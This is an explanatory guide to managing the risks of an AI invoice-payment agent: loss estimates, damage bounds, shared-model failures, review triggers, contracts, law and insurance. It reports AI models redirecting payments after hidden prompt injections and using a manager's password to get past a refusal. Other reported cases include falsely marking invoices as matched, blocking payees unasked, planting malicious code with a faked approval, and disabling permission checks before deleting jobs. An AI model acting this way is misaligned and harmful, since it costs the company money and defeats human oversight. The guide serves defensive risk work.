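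Calculating the average annual loss doesn't require a simulation. With 0.2 successful injections a year and the agent's original access, the expected loss from entry 15 is at most 0.2 × $3 million, or $600,000 a year. With the $200,000 bound, it is at most $40,000 a year. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that every successful injection costs the full bound. Both also use a frequency of 0.2 to isolate the effect of the bound, although this kind of fraud would happen much less often if the agent could no longer change bank details.

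| Successes a year | Expected loss with $3 million bound | Expected loss with $200,000 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $300,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.2 | $600,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.4 | $1,200,000 | $80,000 |

Lowering the bound changes the expected loss far more than doubling or halving the likelihood does. Even if the true likelihood is twice the company's estimate, the expected loss with the lower bound is $80,000, still far less than the $300,000 it would face with the original access and half the estimated likelihood. The full range of evidence for entry 15 is wider, from 0.04 to 1.6 successes a year. That is a factor of 40, while lowering the bound reduces the loss by a factor of 15. But more research would only help the company find its place in that range, whereas a lower bound reduces the expected loss at any likelihood. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management software, similarly advises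 companies to spend less time debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and more time making sure that critical controls work.

An expected loss of $600,000 doesn't describe any actual year, since the company would lose nothing in most years. The curve is more informative. Suppose 60% of successful injections cost $5,000, 30% cost $50,000 and 10% cost the full bound.

| Loss in a year | Chance with original access | Chance after the changes |
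|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 18% | 18% |
| At least $50,000 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| At least $200,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| At least $500,000 | 2.0% | Under 0.01% |
| Average | $63,600 | $7,600 |

Leadership can state its risk appetite in the same form. If it accepted a 10% chance of losing $50,000 but only a 1% chance of losing $500,000, the original access would exceed the second limit and the new access would meet both.

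A company can also add expected losses across entries, whether or not the events are related. The table uses the upper limits for three entries. The agent makes about one duplicate payment a year, at $400, and the company assumes one fraud attempt by an employee every ten years.

| Entry | Events a year | Original access | After the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15: hidden text redirects a payment | 0.2 | $600,000 | $40,000 |
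| 18: invoice paid twice | 1 | $400 | $400 |
| 20: employee redirects payments | 0.1 | $300,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | | $900,400 | $60,400 |

Adding up worst cases takes more care. Entries 15 and 20 could each empty the account, but the company can't lose the same $3 million twice unless it refills the balance in between. A simulation should therefore limit the combined loss from one account as well as the loss from each event.

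### When nobody can estimate the likelihood

A company normally accepts a risk if the exposure is within its risk tolerance, as NIST describes in its December 2025 guidance on estimating cybersecurity risk. This test doesn't work for an event like entry 21, the wrongly blocked payee, if the company is only guessing at the range for its likelihood.

For such an event, the company should compare the damage bound with the largest loss it can afford. If the bound is lower, the company can accept the risk and keep looking for evidence. If it is higher, the company should reduce the agent's access until the bound is within that limit, or not run the agent. Suppose the finance director decides that $250,000 is the largest sudden loss the company could absorb without borrowing. The invoice agent's original bound, $3,430,000 across payments, records and mailbox, is nearly 14 times that limit. The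 reduced bound of $242,500 is only $7,500 below the limit, and it leaves out the cost of stopped deliveries, which the company would have to add for entry 21.

A better filter doesn't help satisfy this rule, because it leaves the bound unchanged. Khoo and colleagues sort controls by whether they reduce impact or likelihood, and they expect significant residual risk even after a company applies several controls.

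The rule is strict because it treats the event as certain. If companies applied it to every risk, many could not own buildings, because a fire could cost more than they can afford. Companies accept that risk because they have long records of how often buildings burn down. The rule can also be too lenient, because it covers only a single loss. Four losses of $200,000 in a year would total $800,000, so the company should suspend the agent after the first until it understands the cause.

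### When ten agents fail together

FAIR's standard treats the factors in an analysis as independent, which is a poor assumption for agents that share a model. Suppose the company runs ten agents on one model. Each agent has its own account, its losses are bounded at $200,000, and it has a 2% chance a year of a failure that costs the full amount. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten agents fail in the same year is 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 100 quadrillion.

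Now suppose a tenth of each agent's failures come from a fault in the shared model, which makes all ten fail at once. The chance of this is a tenth of 2%, or 0.2% a year, which is once in 500 years.

| Company's loss in a year | Independent failures | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| At least $200,000 | 18.3% | 16.8% |
| At least $400,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| At least $600,000 | 0.09% | 0.26% |
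| $2 million | Practically zero | 0.2% |
| Average | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The average loss hardly changes, and the company is slightly more likely to have a year without any loss. All the extra danger is in the worst years. A finance director who compared only averages would overlook a $2 million loss, which is eight times what the company can afford.

To include shared faults in the simulation, the company can draw one more random number at the start of each simulated year to decide whether the shared model fails. If it does, every agent on that model fails too. This is easy if the register has a column for the model, as suggested earlier. It is harder to choose the share of failures to attribute to the shared model. If that share were 1% instead of 10%, the chance of losing $2 million would be 0.02% a year, and if it were 50%, the chance would be 1%.

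There is little evidence on the true share. The closest is an experiment in *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which one agent started a task and a second copy of it continued in the same workspace. Both copies broke the rules in four times as many runs as they would have if their failures were independent, so multiplying separate failure rates can badly understate the chance of a joint failure. The experiment doesn't show how much the shared model contributed, because the copies also shared a task and a workspace.

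Running five agents on each of two suppliers' models would cut the loss from one shared fault to $1 million, but it would roughly double the chance of such a fault, to 0.4% a year. The same hidden text might also fool both models. A more reliable fix is to have all ten agents pay from one account with a single daily cap. If that cap were $100,000 and employees still checked payments within two days, the agents could lose no more than $200,000 in total.

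### Estimating the risk of a change

These figures describe the agents as they run today. Suppose the company wants to refuse any payment above $5,000 and let the agent try again. Last year's log shows which payments this rule would have refused, but not what the agent would have done next. The agent might have split a $6,000 invoice into two payments of $3,000.

In an October 2026 paper, Zhao and colleagues examine how much of the risk of a rule change a company can establish from existing logs. They replay each recorded run up to the step where the old and new rules first differ. If the rules never differ, the log already gives the outcome. If the new rule stops the run, any harm before the stop still counts, and the company must have declared in advance how it values a stopped run. If the agent would have continued differently, the log can't show what would have happened, so the researchers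 restore a saved copy of the system at that point and rerun only the rest.

In the main experiment, an agent typed commands in a sandbox, and any breach of the sandbox's rules counted as harm. The researchers recorded 7,200 runs with every command allowed, then assessed two gates that would refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. They would approve a gate only if they could show, with 95% confidence for each limit, that harm occurred in at most 25% of runs and the agent succeeded in at least 37%.

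| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a refused command | 14% | 41% |
| Harm, using the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm, after rerunning what the log left open | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Decline | Approve |

The researchers couldn't make either decision from the log alone. With the reruns they made both correctly, using half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to be reliable. That comparison leaves out the work of collecting the log, which a company would normally have already. The shortcut of treating every refusal as the end of the run would have led the researchers to approve gate 1. For the invoice agent, the shortcut would mean assuming that a refused payment is never made.

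The log also has to show when harm occurred. When the researchers' log recorded whether harm had occurred but not at which step, the lowest harm rate they could guarantee for a gate that stops runs rose from 6.4% to 15.9%. The accounts department should therefore log the time and order of every action, because a daily total wouldn't show whether a bad payment came before or after the point where a new rule would have stopped the agent.

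Old logs did not help predict the behaviour of a new model, which reproduced none of the 99 recorded runs the researchers tried. A company that changes models should therefore expect to run new tests on its own invoices. The agent also behaved differently when it was told about a gate, abandoning 181 of 400 runs, more than the logs had predicted.

The experiments used mid-sized models from one family, in a sandbox and a simulated airline-booking system, and none of the models was trying to evade oversight. The researchers checked only that they had restored the files correctly. A company can't restore a bank to an earlier state, so it would have to rerun payments against a dummy bank.

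### Whether the numbers are false precision

A common objection to this arithmetic is that it makes guesses look like measurements. The figure of 40 hostile invoices a year is an estimate, the 0.5% success rate is a judgement, and simulating 10,000 years from them adds no evidence. A board that sees a smooth curve may think the company knows far more than it does, whereas everyone understands that a rating of "medium" is vague.

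The objection is valid for single figures. The Open Group distinguishes accuracy from precision. A range is accurate if the true value falls inside it and precise if it is narrow, and an analyst should put accuracy first. Results also shouldn't have more significant digits than the inputs support, so the company should report the $63,600 above to the board as "about $60,000", along with its range.

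Analysts can understate uncertainty even when they use ranges. In one of NIST's examples, a company has a 50% to 70% chance of an attack on its payroll system, and the attack would cost $1.7 million to $2.4 million. NIST multiplies those costs by only the average likelihood, 60%, and suggests recording the exposure as $1.02 million to $1.44 million. Using the full range of likelihoods gives $850,000 to $1.68 million.

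Scoring with a matrix also requires guessing. Whoever scores entry 15 as a 3 has guessed its likelihood, then discarded the range and the reasons. A colleague can check a written estimate of 40 hostile invoices against the mailbox.

An estimate is precise enough if a better one wouldn't change the decision. Suppose the daily reconciliation takes an employee an hour, which costs $10,000 a year, and phoning payees about new bank details costs another $3,000 a year. If one successful injection in ten costs the full bound, lowering the bound from $3 million to $200,000 saves an average of $280,000 per successful injection. The changes then pay for themselves if an injection succeeds more than about once in 22 years. The company's estimate ranges from once in 25 years to more than once a year, and nearly all of that range meets this condition, so the company can make the changes without a better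 estimate of the likelihood.

NIST also recommends comparing past estimates with what happened. For common events such as duplicate payments, the comparison will expose a bad estimate within a year or two. For rare events it takes much longer. If the true chance of entry 15 happening is 18% a year, the company has about a 37% chance of going five years without a case.

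## Owners, review dates, contracts and insurance

Estimates like these go out of date, so each entry needs an owner who will notice and can act. The head of accounts should own most of the invoice agent's entries, because she runs the process that the agent carries out and can stop the agent without asking anyone. The IT department knows the agent's permissions, but it doesn't decide which bills the company pays.

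Entry 20 is an exception. The finance director should own it, because the dishonest employee may work in the accounts department or even run it. The head of technology should own an entry for a fault in a model that ten agents share, because he or she can move all ten to another model.

The owner doesn't have to gather all the evidence. The risk manager can read the supplier's documents and keep the evidence records, while IT supplies the model version, the list of permissions and the logs. The accounts team counts the actual payment errors.

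Someone other than the head of accounts should accept the residual risk, because the head of accounts benefits from the agent's savings and so has a reason to play down its dangers. Many companies limit the loss each manager may accept. For example, the limit might be $25,000 for the head of accounts and $250,000 for the finance director, with anything larger going to the board. These limits should apply to the damage bound. Entry 15 had an average loss of $63,600 a year with the original access, so a limit on average losses would have let the finance director accept a possible loss of $3 million.

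After the changes, the agent's total bound is $242,500, which the finance director may accept. Raising the daily payment cap by $5,000 would add $10,000 over two days, and the board would then have to make the decision. The acceptance should specify the model version and permissions it covers, and should lapse when either changes.

The board needs only a summary of the eight entries. The summary should give the agent's damage bound ($242,500) and the limit on it ($250,000); the chance of a serious loss, meaning $50,000 or more through entry 15 (7.7%), and the limit on that chance (10%); any overdue reviews; and any decision the board has to make.

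### Why a yearly review is too slow

If an entry goes out of date at a random point in the year, the next yearly review is six months away on average. In that time, the invoice agent makes 25,000 payments worth $10 million. If something relevant changes every two months, an entry reviewed each January is out of date from March until the following January.

Suppliers also publish new evidence more than once a year, and incident disclosures follow no schedule. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), so two to four editions could appear between yearly reviews.

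It is better to reopen an entry in response to events. The owner then reads the new evidence, decides whether to change the likelihood, the damage bound or the controls, and dates the decision. "No change" is often the right decision and may take only a few minutes. The times below would suit the invoice agent, but reviews of an agent that only drafts letters could wait longer.

| Event | What to recheck | How fast |
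|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | The damage bound, then every entry the change affects | Before anyone switches it on |
| New model version | All the agent's likelihoods, using the company's own tests | Before the switch; within five working days if the supplier switches without warning, with a lower payment cap until then |
| Bad payment or near miss at the company | The entry it belongs to, and whether the controls worked | The same day |
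| Disclosed incident elsewhere | Whether the agent has similar access and could behave the same way | Two working days |
| Changed supplier rating | The reason for the change, the event rated and the models covered | Five working days |
| Supplier's statement older than the model in use | Whether a newer statement exists; if not, widen the likelihood range | One month |

Reviewing new permissions comes first because they can immediately raise the maximum damage an agent could do. Reviewing an old supplier statement can wait longer because the statement's age makes the estimate less certain without making the agent more dangerous.

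A disclosed incident can be useful even if the company's agent does very different work. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that, in the case of the invented police tip, Claude Haiku 4.5's instructions prohibited several sensitive actions but didn't expressly rule out submitting forms. The owner of the invoice agent's entries could check that agent's instructions for a similar gap. For example, instructions that forbid changing a payee's bank details may not mention creating a second record for the same payee.

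These events reopen an entry only if somebody hears about them, so the risk manager should subscribe to the supplier's announcements and have a deputy who reads them during holidays. A quarterly review is still worth doing to catch anything they miss.

### The rating change of 14 August 2026

When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" on 14 August 2026, a company using Claude to pay invoices had to decide whether to change any entries in its risk register.

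The risk manager should start with Anthropic's own report, because news coverage can misstate what the rating means. SiliconANGLE described the category whose rating had risen as "smaller hazards", separate from catastrophic harm. Anthropic's report lists that category as its first threat model and bases the rating on claims about catastrophic harm. A reader who relied on the article might have raised all eight likelihoods.

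The next step is to check why the rating rose. Anthropic cited uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and a review of the report by Anthropic's own model described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", according to The Next Web. The rise was therefore a judgement that informed people disagreed about. The higher rating also didn't cover Claude Opus 5, the model the invoice agent runs on.

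The incidents themselves are more useful. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real targets on the internet. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to make it look as though someone else had approved the change.

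On 31 August, Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The table compares that behaviour with the invoice agent's entries.

| Entry | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 22: manager's password used to get round a refusal | Reopen | The models also used access nobody had given them to finish a task |
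| 16: unmatched invoices marked as matched | Reopen | Motivated reasoning could lead an agent to treat a near match as a match |
| 15 and 19: hidden text redirects a payment or leaks messages | Leave | The models were pursuing the task they had been set; no outsider had hijacked them |
| 17: one layout misread every time | Leave | This is an honest mistake |
| 18: invoice paid twice | Leave | The fault starts in the payment tool |
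| 20: employee has his own account number entered | Leave | The incidents don't show how a model responds to a dishonest employee |
| 21: payee blocked without asking | Leave | The models weren't acting on a suspicion of wrongdoing |

The rating wouldn't have justified reopening entry 17 either, since thezvi notes that Anthropic's threat model explicitly excludes honest mistakes. Entry 21 is the hardest to decide, because it also involves an agent exceeding its authority. But that agent blocks a payment when nobody asked it to, whereas the models in the incidents overstepped in order to complete a task.

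For entry 22, the company should search the agent's mailbox for passwords and check whether the agent can reach any login that can approve payments. The second check matters because, as the open-source case shows, an approval gives no protection if the agent can grant it to itself. For entry 16, the company could give a copy of the agent 300 varied unmatched invoices and a deadline. If the agent marked none of them as matched, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1% on the chance that it marks any given unmatched invoice as matched.

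The company should also remove the supplier's monitoring from its list of controls. According to the commentary, the cybersecurity incidents all happened in a category of Anthropic's internal traffic of which its automated monitor sampled only 0.2%. At that rate, if an agent misbehaved in ten requests, the monitor would have about a 2% chance of sampling at least one of them. Anthropic may monitor customers' traffic differently, but a customer shouldn't rely on monitoring it can't verify.

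A company that followed the timetable above would have learned little from the new rating. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on Thursday 30 July, so the company would have reopened entries 16 and 22 by Monday 3 August. On 14 August the owner could have recorded the new rating and left the likelihoods unchanged. When Anthropic disclosed the overlooked January incident on 9 September, the owner would have had to check whether the August tests also covered that behaviour.

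An outside opinion would have taken much longer. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of the rating on 20 October, and by then the agent would have handled about 9,200 more invoices.

### What the contract should provide

Some of these reviews depend on information that only the supplier has. Standard contracts promise little of it.

**Notice of model changes.** The copy of OpenAI's customer agreement published by the reseller Carahsoft lets OpenAI update its services periodically and requires it to notify the customer if an update "materially reduces" their functionality. A new model that is more persistent in finishing tasks wouldn't reduce functionality, but it might be more likely to use a manager's password. *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a summary by the terms-tracking website ConductAtlas, mentions 30 days' notice for some modifications. The company should ask whether these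 include changes to a model's behaviour or safeguards. A better clause would give the company 30 days' written notice of a new version and let it stay on the old one while it tests the new one.

OpenAI's *Business terms* commit it to maintaining an information security programme, which is useful if someone breaks into OpenAI, but a customer also needs to know when the model it uses has taken unauthorised actions elsewhere. Anthropic notified the parties affected by its four incidents, but other customers had to rely on its public announcements. The company could ask for direct notice within five working days of such an announcement. A small customer may not get that clause, but subscribing to the announcements is a reasonable substitute.

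**Access to logs.** The company should keep its own record of every tool the agent calls, because the supplier may delete its copy. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to the same commentary on its report. If the agent changes a payee's bank details, the payee might not complain for a month, and by then the supplier's record could be gone.

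The commentary also includes an example of why logs matter. One of Anthropic's employees gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, it started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the problem only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because nothing had monitored it.

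**Liability.** ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic caps a business customer's damages at the fees it paid in the previous 12 months and excludes consequential losses, such as lost profits and lost data. OpenAI's cap is also tied to 12 months of spending, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. If the invoice agent's model costs $12,000 a year, the company could normally recover at most 6% of a $200,000 loss, or 0.4% of a $3 million loss.

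A company would find it hard to recover a loss from its supplier. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make the customer responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI's terms changed on 30 September 2026 for people who use its "Dots" agents. Users must now give clear instructions, set limits and monitor the agents, and they are liable for the transactions the agents make. The register should therefore assume that the supplier will pay nothing towards any loss, unless a lawyer has good reason to expect more.

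Anthropic's cap doesn't apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover certain claims by third parties. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include an indemnity for claims that a model's output infringes somebody's intellectual property. None of the invoice agent's eight entries involves such a claim.

Those service terms also override the customer's main agreement if the two conflict, and OpenAI updated them on 13 November 2026. A company that negotiates a better notice clause should make sure the contract gives that clause priority over the service terms, including later versions.

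Both suppliers can also suspend a customer's access. Anthropic may do so without liability for the interruption, and OpenAI may do so if the law requires it, the customer breaks the terms, or suspension is necessary to prevent harm. The company should therefore keep a way to pay urgent bills without the agent.

### When a product vendor stands in between

If the company buys its agent ready-made, the model supplier usually makes its promises to the product vendor, not to the company. The vendor can pass on only the warnings it receives. The vendor may also switch to another supplier's model, which would immediately make the company's evidence records out of date.

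Using a cloud platform can split responsibility in a similar way. In its terms for customers using Claude through Google's Vertex AI, Anthropic (2024) said it was not responsible for Google's platform and warned that changes to it could materially affect customers' use of Claude. Customers also had to notify Anthropic promptly if they believed an outsider had gained access to the service.

The company should ask the vendor to name the model and version, give notice before changing either, forward the supplier's incident notices, and provide the agent's logs in a form the company can keep. If the vendor refuses, the company can still cap payments at the bank, deny the agent permission to change bank details, reconcile every payment and test the product on its own invoices. These controls should be strict enough to protect the company even if the vendor tells it nothing.

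### Legal duties on the deploying company

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

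An agent that only pays suppliers' bills probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's list covers areas such as employment, education and people's access to credit. It could become high-risk if the company also used it to rank job applicants. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that standalone systems already on the EU market before December 2027 will generally be subject to the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. A new model or a new permission might count as a substantial modification, so the company should record when it makes these changes.

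Companies that deploy AI in the EU must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use it, whether or not the system is high-risk. For the invoice agent, this could include showing clerks what a hidden instruction looks like.

Financial firms in the EU have had stricter duties since 17 January 2025 under DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. They remain fully responsible for risks from outside technology providers and must keep a register of their contracts with them. They must also review their framework for technology risk at least once a year and after major incidents. If a provider supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the firm audit the provider and require the provider to give notice of developments that could materially affect the service. A bank that uses a hosted model for such a function therefore has a legal reason to insist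 on these terms, which other customers can only request.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on third-party relationships in June 2023. It covers planning the relationship, checking the provider, negotiating the contract, monitoring the provider and ending the relationship. Using a third party doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and follow the law. The guidance isn't legally binding, but bank examiners can criticise unsafe practices. A separate rule requires banks to notify their regulator of a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that it has occurred.

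The invented company isn't a bank, so neither DORA nor the American guidance applies to it. It can still use them as a checklist when negotiating with a vendor.

### What insurance may leave out

Crime insurance is the policy most likely to pay for losses under entries 15 and 20, since it commonly covers theft by employees and some kinds of payment fraud. If a fraudster tricks an employee into making a payment, insurers often cover the loss separately, with a lower limit. A $100,000 limit would cover at most half of a $200,000 loss, before any deductible.

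In entry 15, however, the fraudster tricks an agent. If the policy covers only the deception of an employee, the insurer could argue that no employee was deceived and refuse to pay. The company should ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether the policy covers instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

Some insurers are also excluding AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These policies mainly cover injury to other people and damage to their property, so the exclusions make little difference to a company that loses its own money. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies such as directors' liability insurance. It removes cover for claims arising from any use of AI. Such an exclusion could leave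 directors without cover if shareholders sued them over an account emptied by an AI agent.

Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures. Armilla, which launched such a product with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025, assesses a system before insuring it and covers losses if the system later performs worse than expected. A company seeking this kind of cover would benefit from test results for its own agent.

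Insurers commonly ask applicants for crime insurance who can change payees' bank details and whether someone phones the payee to confirm. An answer that was true when clerks did this work may become untrue if the company gives the job to an agent. The insurer could then dispute a claim for the kind of fraud in entry 15. The head of accounts should therefore check the insurance application, as well as the register, before giving the agent a new permission.
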